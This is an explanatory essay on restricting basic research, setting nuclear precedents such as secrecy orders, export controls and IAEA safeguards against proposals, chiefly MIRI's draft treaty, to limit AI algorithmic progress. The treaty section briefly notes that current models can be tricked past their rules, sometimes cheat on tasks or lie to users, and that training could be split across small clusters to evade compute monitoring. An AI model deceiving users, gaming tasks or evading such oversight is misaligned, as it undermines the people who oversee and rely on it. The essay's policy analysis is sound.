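# Restricting basic research: nuclear precedents and the case of AI algorithms

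## How research can be restricted, and why cheaper methods cause concern

Research restrictions are government rules that limit who may conduct, fund, publish or share scientific work. The best-known ones concern nuclear weapons. Since the 1940s, the United States and a handful of other states have kept secret, or kept from foreigners, much of what their scientists know about weapon design and uranium enrichment, the process that raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium until it can fuel a reactor or, at high levels, a bomb. Some researchers now propose similar limits on algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence, meaning improvements in method that let a developer train an equally capable AI system with less computing, or a more capable one with the same computing. In both fields, the concern is that a cheaper way to build something dangerous lets more people build it and weakens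 any control that depends on its being expensive.

### Where a government can step in

Suppose a physicist at an American university thinks she has found a cheaper way to enrich uranium. The government could forbid her to work on it, refuse to fund the work, keep her from publishing, block the patent, or stop her from sharing the results with foreigners. These measures restrict very different amounts of research, and governments have used some of them far more readily than others.

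Outright bans on research are rare. The clearest example comes from Germany after the Second World War, which the four occupying powers governed through the Control Council. The council's *Control of Scientific Research* (1946) prohibited all research, applied or fundamental, of a "wholly or primarily military nature". It prohibited other fundamental research only if the work needed installations that, because of their size or special construction, would also be valuable for military research. A German physicist could therefore continue theoretical work if the zone commander had authorised his institute, but could not do experiments that needed such installations. The law also banned applied nuclear physics, and serious violations could carry the death penalty.

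American officials drafted much the same rule for Japan that December. The State–War–Navy Coordinating Committee's *Appendix "B" of SWNCC 52/23* (1946) was more specific about enrichment and would have banned research aimed at separating fissionable isotopes, except in minute quantities for fundamental science. The text was a basis for discussion among the Allies, not an adopted policy. Both countries were under military occupation, which makes them weak models for a limit that a state would have to accept voluntarily.

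A government can refuse to fund research much more easily than it can ban it. The United States Government (2026) did this for part of biology in July 2026, when it barred federal funds for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful in any of seven listed ways. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such work can lose her grant and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions that take no federal funds are only strongly encouraged to follow the rule, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research by all American entities would require new legislation. A similar funding rule would have little effect on the most advanced AI work, since private companies pay for most of it.

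Governments also restrict research at the publication stage, mainly by classifying it, though scientists sometimes withhold papers voluntarily, as American fission researchers did before the government took over the work.

Patents are a less familiar way to control research. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can put a secrecy order on a patent application if it believes that disclosure would harm national security. The patent office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, with 356 new ones that year, up from 125 the year before. The Navy and the Air Force accounted for most of the new orders, and the Department of Energy, which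 runs the American nuclear weapons complex, for only one. Some orders apply to private inventors in whose work the government has no property interest. The Federation of American Scientists counted 39 of these "John Doe" orders in fiscal 2017 and none in fiscal 2024. The government can impose a secrecy order only when somebody applies for a patent, so a company can avoid one by keeping its method as a trade secret.

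### Classification, export control and safeguards

Export control governs what may be shared with foreigners. People often confuse it with classification and with international inspections (safeguards). The three differ in whom they bind, when they apply and what happens to someone who breaks them.

Classification is a government's legal designation of information as secret. It mostly binds officials, soldiers and contractors who have security clearances and have agreed to keep such information secret. If they leak it, they can lose their clearances and be prosecuted. Information usually becomes classified when an official designates it, but American nuclear law is an exception. The Atomic Energy Act makes a whole category of information, called Restricted Data, secret unless the government declassifies it. On a disputed reading of the law, known as "born secret", this includes ideas that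 private scientists have on their own.

Export control applies to anyone who holds a controlled item, whether a company or a professor. The holder needs a licence before sending the goods, software or know-how to a foreign recipient, and faces fines or prison for sending them without one. Citizens may still discuss the same material among themselves. American law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). A large exception covers fundamental research, which Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* describes as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as long as the researchers have accepted no restrictions for security or commercial reasons. Somewhat oddly, this means a professor who intends to publish her results can generally discuss them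 with a foreign student without a licence, while a company engineer who intends to keep a similar result private may need one.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department extended export controls to AI by telling Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that treating a model as a controlled item, and access to it as an export, was new law. The order concerned finished models and not research into methods, but the episode shows how hard it is to target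 export controls precisely when the goods are digital. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, argues more broadly that controls on software and data have historically been far less successful than controls on physical goods.

Safeguards bind states, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, checks that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Each state declares the material it holds, and inspectors count and measure it. The nuclear-policy analyst James Acton explains in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that this accounting is possible because uranium-235 does not appear or vanish outside a reactor. The amount that enters an enrichment plant must therefore equal the amount that leaves in the product and the waste,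 so a shortfall suggests diversion.

Inspectors cannot stop a determined state. Acton notes that analysts often compare safeguards to burglar alarms rather than door locks. A state that cheats risks a formal finding of noncompliance from the IAEA's Board of Governors, followed by whatever penalties other states choose to impose. The IAEA has no general power to forbid dangerous research, and the standard safeguards agreement does not limit which nuclear activities a state may pursue, provided the state declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors check it. National governments impose most limits on nuclear research.

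### Why a cheaper enrichment process matters

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors need a somewhat higher concentration, and weapons need a much higher one. The same technology can produce uranium for both, so a plant that makes reactor fuel raises a concern for neighbouring countries that a reactor alone does not.

The high cost of uranium enrichment has helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 2016, Acton estimated that developing a meaningful enrichment capability would cost at least a few hundred million dollars, and counted fourteen states that operated enrichment plants. The size of the plants has also helped, because large plants show up in satellite images and use noticeable amounts of power.

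Laser enrichment could weaken both protections. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant able to produce enough material for at least one weapon a year could be smaller than a basketball court. Such a plant would use less electricity than a centrifuge plant, and many of its components have ordinary industrial and medical uses, so buying them would reveal less about the plant's purpose. Francis Slakey and Linda Cohen, in an opinion piece that the American Physical Society quotes, warned of enrichment technologies "so cheap and so small that they would be virtually undetectable by satellites". However, the Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that a covert programme would still need rare expertise and that many states would still find it hard to get high-powered lasers.

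The United States' handling of SILEX, the leading laser enrichment process, illustrates how seldom governments consider whether a cheaper method should raise concern. General Electric acquired the rights in 2006, and in 2009 its joint venture with Hitachi applied for a licence to build a commercial plant. The American Physical Society petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses such plants, to make applicants submit a proliferation review, as Physics World's *US physicists call for change in nuclear licensing* reported. By Acton's account, the commission thought its only role in nonproliferation was to oversee how the company handled classified information, and that the rest belonged to the executive branch. The executive branch did not take it up, and the commission granted the licence in 2012. The only assessment by anyone with detailed knowledge of the process came from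 the company. It was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

Acton does not think the answer was obvious, but he complains that nobody with authority tried to work it out. Meanwhile, the firm that now holds the project finished a large demonstration in 2025 and aims to sell enrichment by 2030.

A government that asked the question would have roughly the options Acton lists for any new nuclear technology. It could develop the technology and refuse to share it, develop it and sell it under inspection, or leave it undeveloped and urge others to do the same. The United States has mostly taken the last course with reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from spent fuel, since 1976, though even there it has continued to do basic research.

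### What algorithmic progress is

A developer trains an AI system by running a very large computation that adjusts its model weights, the numbers that make up the system. Engineers measure the size of this computation in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations it performs. The system's quality depends partly on how many operations the developer can afford and partly on how well the training method uses them.

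Suppose training an AI system takes 20,000 chips running for three months, and someone finds a method that halves the computing needed. A company with 10,000 chips can now train that system in the same three months, and a company with 20,000 chips can train a system that used to need 40,000.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the gain to the smaller company the access effect and the gain to the larger one the performance effect. They write the relation as

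$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where $i$ is the money spent, $f_h$ turns money into computing operations, and $f_a$ turns operations into performance $p$. Better chips improve $f_h$ and better algorithms improve $f_a$. Their example is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to a set accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. On their estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, hardware explains a factor of four out of some two hundred, and better methods presumably explain most of the rest.

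Chip controls reduce the operations a country can run but do not affect $f_a$ in the formula, so every published improvement in method lets the country do more with the chips it already has. A legal cap on the size of training runs has the same weakness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes to ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about $4 \times 10^{24}$. If better methods halved the required compute twice, a system like it would come down to the cap with no change in the law and no extra chips.

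### The analogy and where it strains

Better enrichment processes and better training methods both make a dangerous capability cheaper and make monitoring its physical inputs less useful. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) calls it a fortunate similarity that both technologies require physical inputs that can be monitored: enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and advanced chips for a large AI model.

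The comparison between uranium enrichment and AI training is imperfect, first because AI has many more uses than enriched uranium. Enriched uranium is used mainly in reactors and bombs, and Acton puts enrichment at no more than about 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so a country loses very little by forgoing a cheaper process. A method that makes AI training cheaper helps people building medical software as well as people building something dangerous, and a ban would take it from all of them.

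Every enrichment method needs uranium, however efficient it is. AI training needs chips, but these can also run many other kinds of program. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that chips are a poor counterpart to fissile material, citing reports of large-scale smuggling into China. Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which states could find and monitor. Even if they are right about the chips, inspectors cannot weigh an algorithm as they can uranium, and copying one leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find. Similarly, a developer that publishes a trained system's weights loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

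The performance effect has no close nuclear equivalent either. Cheaper training lets the leading AI company build a stronger system than any that exists, whereas cheaper enrichment gives an established nuclear power more of a material it already has. A limit on AI methods would therefore hold back the leaders as well as the latecomers, which is why some supporters want one.

The nuclear record is still useful. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it and argues that we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

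People who accept that cheaper methods spread dangerous capabilities fall roughly into three camps on what to do about it. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself, through a treaty banning work on algorithms that lead toward superintelligence. A second camp would leave published science alone and guard the hardware, the model weights and the companies' secrets, much as nuclear states guard fissile material. A third would keep research open, on the premise that open science gives the country practising it a strategic advantage, which is also the premise of a Reagan-era directive still in force.

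## The case for restricting AI research by treaty

Scher and colleagues call banning research controversial and normally a mistake. They support it in this case because they want to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Someone who sees no need for the halt has little reason to accept the research limits, so the case for the limits has to start with the case for the halt.

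Scher and colleagues worry that a developer will build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, which is called the alignment problem. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line, and nobody can explain why it made a particular choice by looking at its model weights. Developers also still fail at problems that look much easier. Users can trick leading models into breaking their rules, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops progress toward superintelligence until the danger has passed, which could take decades.

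A six-month pause could rely on limits on chips alone, because training methods would not improve much in that time. They would improve much more over decades, so chip limits alone would not be enough for a halt that long.

### Why a cap on training would not hold

The draft agreement controls hardware first. It would cap training runs at $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 cost around $500,000 in 2025.) Owners of smaller clusters could use them unsupervised. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, which they consider somewhat impractical for anyone hoping to train a prohibited model on undeclared chips.

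That protection depends on how much computing a given capability takes. Scher and colleagues at MIRI use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same degree of control, inspectors would have to find clusters a third as large as the year before. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

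Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, according to Ho and colleagues, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If methods improved steadily by a factor of three each year, governments would see the agreement weakening and have time to respond. Another jump of that size might give them very little warning. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about methods that make much better use of computing after the main training run, when developers fine-tune a model or people use it.

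Their last reason is that somebody might find an alternative to deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that the leading systems depend on. An alternative might need so much less computing that limits on chips would do little to stop it. They point out that humans learn from much less data than current AI systems do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms exist. This is the most speculative part of the case, since nobody has such an alternative, but a treaty meant to last for decades has to allow for the possibility.

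Limits on chips might not stop the research, because some experiments need only a few chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations in two well-known models took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. Under the agreement, a researcher could own that much hardware without declaring it.

### How quickly the cap would wear away

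Take a model that needs $10^{24}$ FLOP to train today, right at the limit. If the computing needed falls by a factor of $g$ every year, then after $t$ years the time to train an equally capable model on 16 H100s is

$$T(t) = \frac{730}{g^{t}} \text{ days}$$

Scher and colleagues calculate that the run takes two years, or 730 days, if the chips use 8-bit numbers and operate at half their theoretical speed. They call this assumption realistic but optimistic. With $g = 3$, four years of progress cut the compute requirement by a factor of 81, to about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, so the run takes nine days. The table repeats the calculation for a slower and a faster rate of progress.

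| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after four years | Time on 16 H100s after four years | Years until the run falls below $10^{22}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | $2.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 144 days | 11.4 |
| 3x | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 9 days | 4.2 |
| 6x | $7.7 \times 10^{20}$ | 14 hours | 2.6 |

Once the run falls below $10^{22}$ FLOP, it needs no approval, even inside a monitored facility. At 1.5x a year, that would take more than a decade. At 6x, it would happen before the agreement's first review conference, which MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts at three years, though officials could change the thresholds before then.

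All of this assumes that the yearly rate stays constant and holds for training runs of this size. Neither is certain. Scher notes that several of the most important innovations gave different gains at small and large scales.

The example also shows only that the cap would stop working, not that a catastrophe would follow. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because, they say, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. The calculation is more worrying if the training run still lasts two years. After four years of progress at 3x a year, the same 16 chips could then produce a model that would take about $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train today. GPT-4 was the first model estimated to have passed $10^{25}$.

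Governments could instead lower the cap as methods improve, as an earlier treaty draft proposed. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also proposed a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, with regulation starting at $10^{21}$. Member states would meet at least once a year to review the cap, expecting to have to lower it. The draft defines an "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques that reduces the computing, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI, or that improves what AI can do. This definition would also work for a research ban, but the draft does not include one.

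If the compute needed for training keeps falling 3x a year, governments could maintain the two-year barrier only by shrinking the largest permitted undeclared cluster along with the cap. After four years, that limit would fall from 16 H100s to a fifth of one. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a fifth of an H100 is roughly one home computer. Governments would then have to inspect people's homes, accept that the cap has failed, or try to slow the research that is reducing the compute needed for training. Scher and colleagues would start slowing that research before governments face this choice.

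### What Article VIII would restrict

Article VIII of the MIRI draft limits research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. It calls this work Restricted Research and lists four kinds:

- improvements in training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computing needed to get there
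- methods for training across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or for getting around the FLOP thresholds
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips and their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The draft includes chip design because more efficient chips reduce a data centre's electricity use, which makes it easier to hide. It includes scattered training because inspectors would be looking for large clusters. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent workshop papers describes work by Robi Rahman, who simulated training across many linked clusters, each too small for regulators to track. He found that a developer could pass $10^{26}$ FLOP this way, a hundred times the treaty's cap, with under $4 billion of hardware. That price would not deter a government that badly wanted a frontier model.

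Under the draft, research on specific applications stays legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Its examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, which it says governments should encourage.

An expert agency called the Coalition Technical Body would administer the rules. Its Research Controls division would sort all Restricted Research into two classes, Controlled and Banned. Scientists could continue with Controlled Research, but their governments would have to monitor it and open it to the division for review. Governments could not conduct Banned Research and would have to prevent anyone in their territory from conducting it. The draft does not assign the four kinds of research to these classes. Scher does not either, and examines only how inspectors could check compliance once the research has been classified.

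Member states may not conduct Banned Research, or assist, encourage or share it. Under the draft, this includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. The American rule on gain-of-function research withholds federal money, whereas Article VIII would also forbid a graduate seminar on Banned Research. Scher and colleagues made the list long to prevent people from evading the rules by spreading a project across borders. If a company in one country hired an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments would have a duty to stop it.

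Article IX would add checks on researchers and require penalties, which Scher thinks could include prison. He expects most of the effect to come from people and companies obeying the law. He guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

The Research Controls division could also change all of these boundaries, including the definition of Restricted Research. The drafters want that flexibility because they cannot predict which lines of work will become dangerous. For example, research on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently might need to be restricted later. But a scientist starting a three-year project could not be sure that it would still be legal at the end.

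### The earlier draft on the book's website

A broader version of the treaty appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. This version's research clause, Article VIII, covers any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that would raise their capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. This includes small improvements and those that do not lead toward superintelligence. It also covers all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, which the later draft restricts only if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence. The clause has no exemption for research on specific applications, although another article lets the treaty's council authorise particular training activities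 for purposes such as medicine or self-driving vehicles.

The definitions are equally broad. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists architectures, optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's weights), tokenisers (which split text into pieces), data curation and training algorithms among the methods it covers. It excludes prompting because prompting leaves the weights unchanged.

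Suppose a student finds a tokeniser that makes training 2 percent cheaper. Her work is Restricted Research under the website's wording but probably not under the later wording, since 2 percent is not a dramatic improvement. This makes the later draft much easier for universities to accept. But twelve separate methods that each make training 10 percent more efficient would together make it 3.1 times as efficient, which is a year of progress at the rate Scher and colleagues assume. If the division judged each paper on its own, it could let through the steady improvement that they give as their first reason for limiting research.

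In their notes to the later draft, however, they write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. That ban is quite different in scope from the one in the article, and the Research Controls division would have to choose between them.

The drafts also differ on who has final authority over the limits on research. In the website's draft, the head of the treaty agency can change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless a council of fifteen states approves it, by majority vote if necessary. In the later draft, the council starts with only the United States and China and acts by consensus, and either country can veto the agency's decisions, according to MIRI. Under the website's draft, other countries could outvote the United States on what American scientists may study. The later draft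 removes that possibility but lets China veto changes the United States wants in order to close gaps in the limits.

### The precedents they claim

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for nearly every article. Their main precedent for controlling information is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, with its "born secret" doctrine. They would model the Research Controls division on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that they say makes the everyday decisions about what counts as a nuclear secret. They also cite deemed-export rules, the Invention Secrecy Act, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which restrict exports of military technology. The US government used those regulations until 1996 to hold back private development of cryptography.

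The drafters also cite programs aimed at scientists themselves. In the last months of the Second World War, Britain and the United States ran the Alsos Mission to capture German nuclear scientists and keep them from the Soviet Union. Under Project Overcast, also called Operation Paperclip, the United States then hired German rocket engineers. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear researchers employed in peaceful work. The drafters conclude that a government can influence what scientists work on by paying them as well as by threatening them, which would matter to AI researchers who lost their jobs under the treaty.

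They also cite one case of scientists restraining themselves, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

### Objections and replies

Critics could object that a research ban would cover far too much. Scher and colleagues hope to keep the limits relatively narrow, with negligible damage outside AI, though they accept that the ban might have to be somewhat broad within the field. The exemption for applications is meant to keep out much of what the ban might otherwise cover. They also suggest a list of approved methods for the medium-sized training runs that the agreement would still allow, so that developers would know what they could safely use.

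I am not convinced

A sceptical computer scientist might doubt that anyone could apply this exemption for applications, because general methods often start out as specific ones. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper on machine translation, and an official who read it that year could reasonably have classed it as an application. The reply to the objection about breadth rests on the hope that someone can write a workable list, and nobody has written one yet.

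The drafters concede more on authoritarian misuse, accepting that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training runs and records of what researchers are doing. They respond that the current path is worse, because if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear publications, and that narrow powers, transparency and shared international control would reduce the risk of abuse.

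This reply is convincing only to people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. If superintelligence is far off, the treaty would impose the surveillance now and prevent very little. The reply is also about a superintelligence that does what its owners want, and Scher and colleagues do not expect the current path to produce one. Their main fear is extinction, and most people would accept a lot of surveillance to avoid that if they believed the danger was real.

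Some AI developers hope that a short pause would be enough because AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. If they are right, the case for restricting research is much weaker, since a cap on training would not have time to become ineffective. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems might not be capable enough to do this work, and that more capable ones might not be trustworthy enough. They consider the plan an irresponsible gamble, though they do not claim that it must fail.

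Advocates of a treaty agree with their critics that the political will for one does not exist. MIRI replies that many policies look impossible until a crisis or a shift in opinion makes them possible, and proposes working toward an agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. Next they would open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. Limits on research would come last, in the full agreement.

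Waiting has its own risks, though. In a paper that MIRI summarises, Peter Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrict AI at all as hardware spreads, algorithms improve and developers release models that can automate AI research. Once such models exist, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how developers train new ones. So an event alarming enough to create the political will for a treaty might come too late for the treaty to work.

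### Support in late 2026

Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Scher and colleagues want the same halt, but they would also limit research.

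Proposals from inside the industry are milder. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that number of signatories on 28 July, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) later put it at over 1,300. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories are worried about AI systems that do AI research and want governments to be able to slow it down, but they do not ask governments to do so yet or to ban any line of research.

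In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan.

A paper published around the start of October goes somewhat further. Its authors include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Pachocki, and Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, all writing in a personal capacity. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the paper proposes limits on how fast capabilities may grow and monitoring of high-stakes experiments, with the power to stop them. Stopping experiments case by case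 does restrict research, but it is much narrower than a general ban on teaching or publishing better training methods.

Governments have done less. After a summit in September, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In the staged plan MIRI describes, a communication channel comes early, well before any limit on research.

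On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. The waiting period would slow research by AI systems without forbidding any of it. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to humans. Their limits would apply to the finished system, so researchers could keep improving the methods. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. Ya Libnan notes that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay.

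Amodei's disagreement with the MIRI researchers is more basic than tactics. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Amodei as writing that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. If so, developers mainly need time to make those choices well, and a slower pace gives them that time. Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows what the right choices are, so they would stop the research that keeps bringing superintelligence closer.

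## The cases for leaving published research alone

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in San Francisco finds a training method that halves the computing a model needs. Under the MIRI draft treaty, she might have broken the law just by looking for it. Many people who worry about more efficient training methods would still let her look. Some would want her company to use the method and keep it from China, while others would want her to publish it. Neither group would restrict the open literature, so a professor who found the same method could publish it in a journal.

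### Guarding materials instead of ideas

People who want to guard AI's physical inputs argue that a government can more realistically control chips than ideas. A chip is in one place at a time, and making, shipping, buying and powering it all leave traces. Any number of people can know the same idea, and a scientist can carry it across a border undetected.

Karl Muth, who teaches at the University of Chicago, would keep strict controls on the material used in nuclear weapons but stop trying to hide basic weapon designs. In *Open-Source Nukes* (2025), he even proposes publishing some older, tested designs. The basic designs date from the 1940s, and knowledge of them spreads every year, while uranium becomes no more common. He also thinks publication would protect people who live near secret test sites, because a state with a reliable design would have less need to experiment. His model is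 Volvo, which patented the three-point seat belt and then let every other carmaker use it.

Muth calls this a minority view. His case for guarding the material is much stronger than his case for giving away the designs, because a tested design would spare a new nuclear state work as well as accidents.

His argument also fits AI less well than it first seems to. A basic bomb design does not help a state get fissile material, but a training method that halves the computing needed has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. The closest nuclear counterpart to such a method is a cheaper enrichment process, and Muth's argument depends on there not being one. He writes that uranium has not become meaningfully easier to enrich to weapons grade. If laser enrichment changes that, the scarcity he relies on will shrink. Anyone who relies on materials being scarce therefore has a reason to worry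 about research that makes them less scarce.

Controls on materials have the practical advantage that nobody has to decide which ideas are dangerous. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, told Ezra Klein of the New York Times in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming* (2025) that chip controls were "robustly good". He meant that a government could adopt them to gain time even before it knew what else it would need to do.

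### Company secrets and the national lead

Chip controls do not limit how well a rival uses the chips it has. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for guarding the methods too. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, is mostly about theft by the Chinese state. He wants companies to protect their model weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs they have not published.

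He estimates that methods improve by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. A company whose methods are $t$ years ahead can therefore get as much out of its chips as a rival with

$$10^{0.5t}$$

times as many. A lead of two years is worth 10 times the computing and a lead of four years 100 times, which is the range he gives for the value of the secrets. A lead of two months is worth only about 20 percent. He complains that Washington was willing to cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars to make computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese companies, while American companies leaked methods worth just as much.

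Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that AI companies' methods needed protecting sooner than their models' weights. A stolen copy of GPT-4 would soon be out of date, but a stolen method would improve every model the thief trained afterwards. He also believed that companies were running out of text to train on and were then inventing the methods they would need next.

His plan can leave universities alone because he thinks they have little worth stealing. He says nearly all progress at the frontier happens inside the leading companies, which have stopped publishing it. Perhaps only a few dozen people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, so the company could vet them, keep them apart from other teams and watch them closely. Trading firms already protect their secrets in a similar way, even though an employee could give away a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation.

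He thinks companies would need the government's help against a determined Chinese effort. He would have researchers work in secure rooms with security clearances, constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave. He also says that only a government can threaten leakers with prison. A policy that leaves published research alone could therefore be very restrictive for the people who do most of the important research.

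Companies might object that this would slow them down. Aschenbrenner replies that the United States would do better to progress at 90 percent of its present speed and keep the results than to go at full speed and have China steal everything. A company that accepted the delay alone would fall behind its competitors, so he wants them all to accept it.

He also argues that a longer lead matters for safety. A country one or two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure that a superintelligence would behave as intended, but a country only one or two months ahead could not stop without risking defeat.

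The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen shared his low opinion of the companies' security, comparing it to Swiss cheese (Hetzner, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, 2024). Andreessen assumed that China was already downloading American AI research every night.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts are more doubtful. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most knowledge work at least as well as people, by about 2027. Kannegieter (2024) replied in *AI Timelines and National Security* that this date depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If AGI takes much longer, rivals have more time to catch up on their own, and protecting the methods of 2024 matters less. Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders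 cannot easily tell whether he was right, because thefts are usually kept secret and a Chinese company that uses the same method may have invented it independently.

Governments have not reacted as Aschenbrenner expected, either. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares the essay's forecasts with later events and finds commercial deals and looser export controls where he had predicted a security response. The US government has relaxed its controls on chips, which were supposed to be easy to restrict.

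### Why a lead is different from a halt

Aschenbrenner and the MIRI researchers both assume that methods improve about threefold each year, and both think a careless race to superintelligence could end in disaster. But the MIRI researchers want nobody to build it, while Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build it first, with time to spare.

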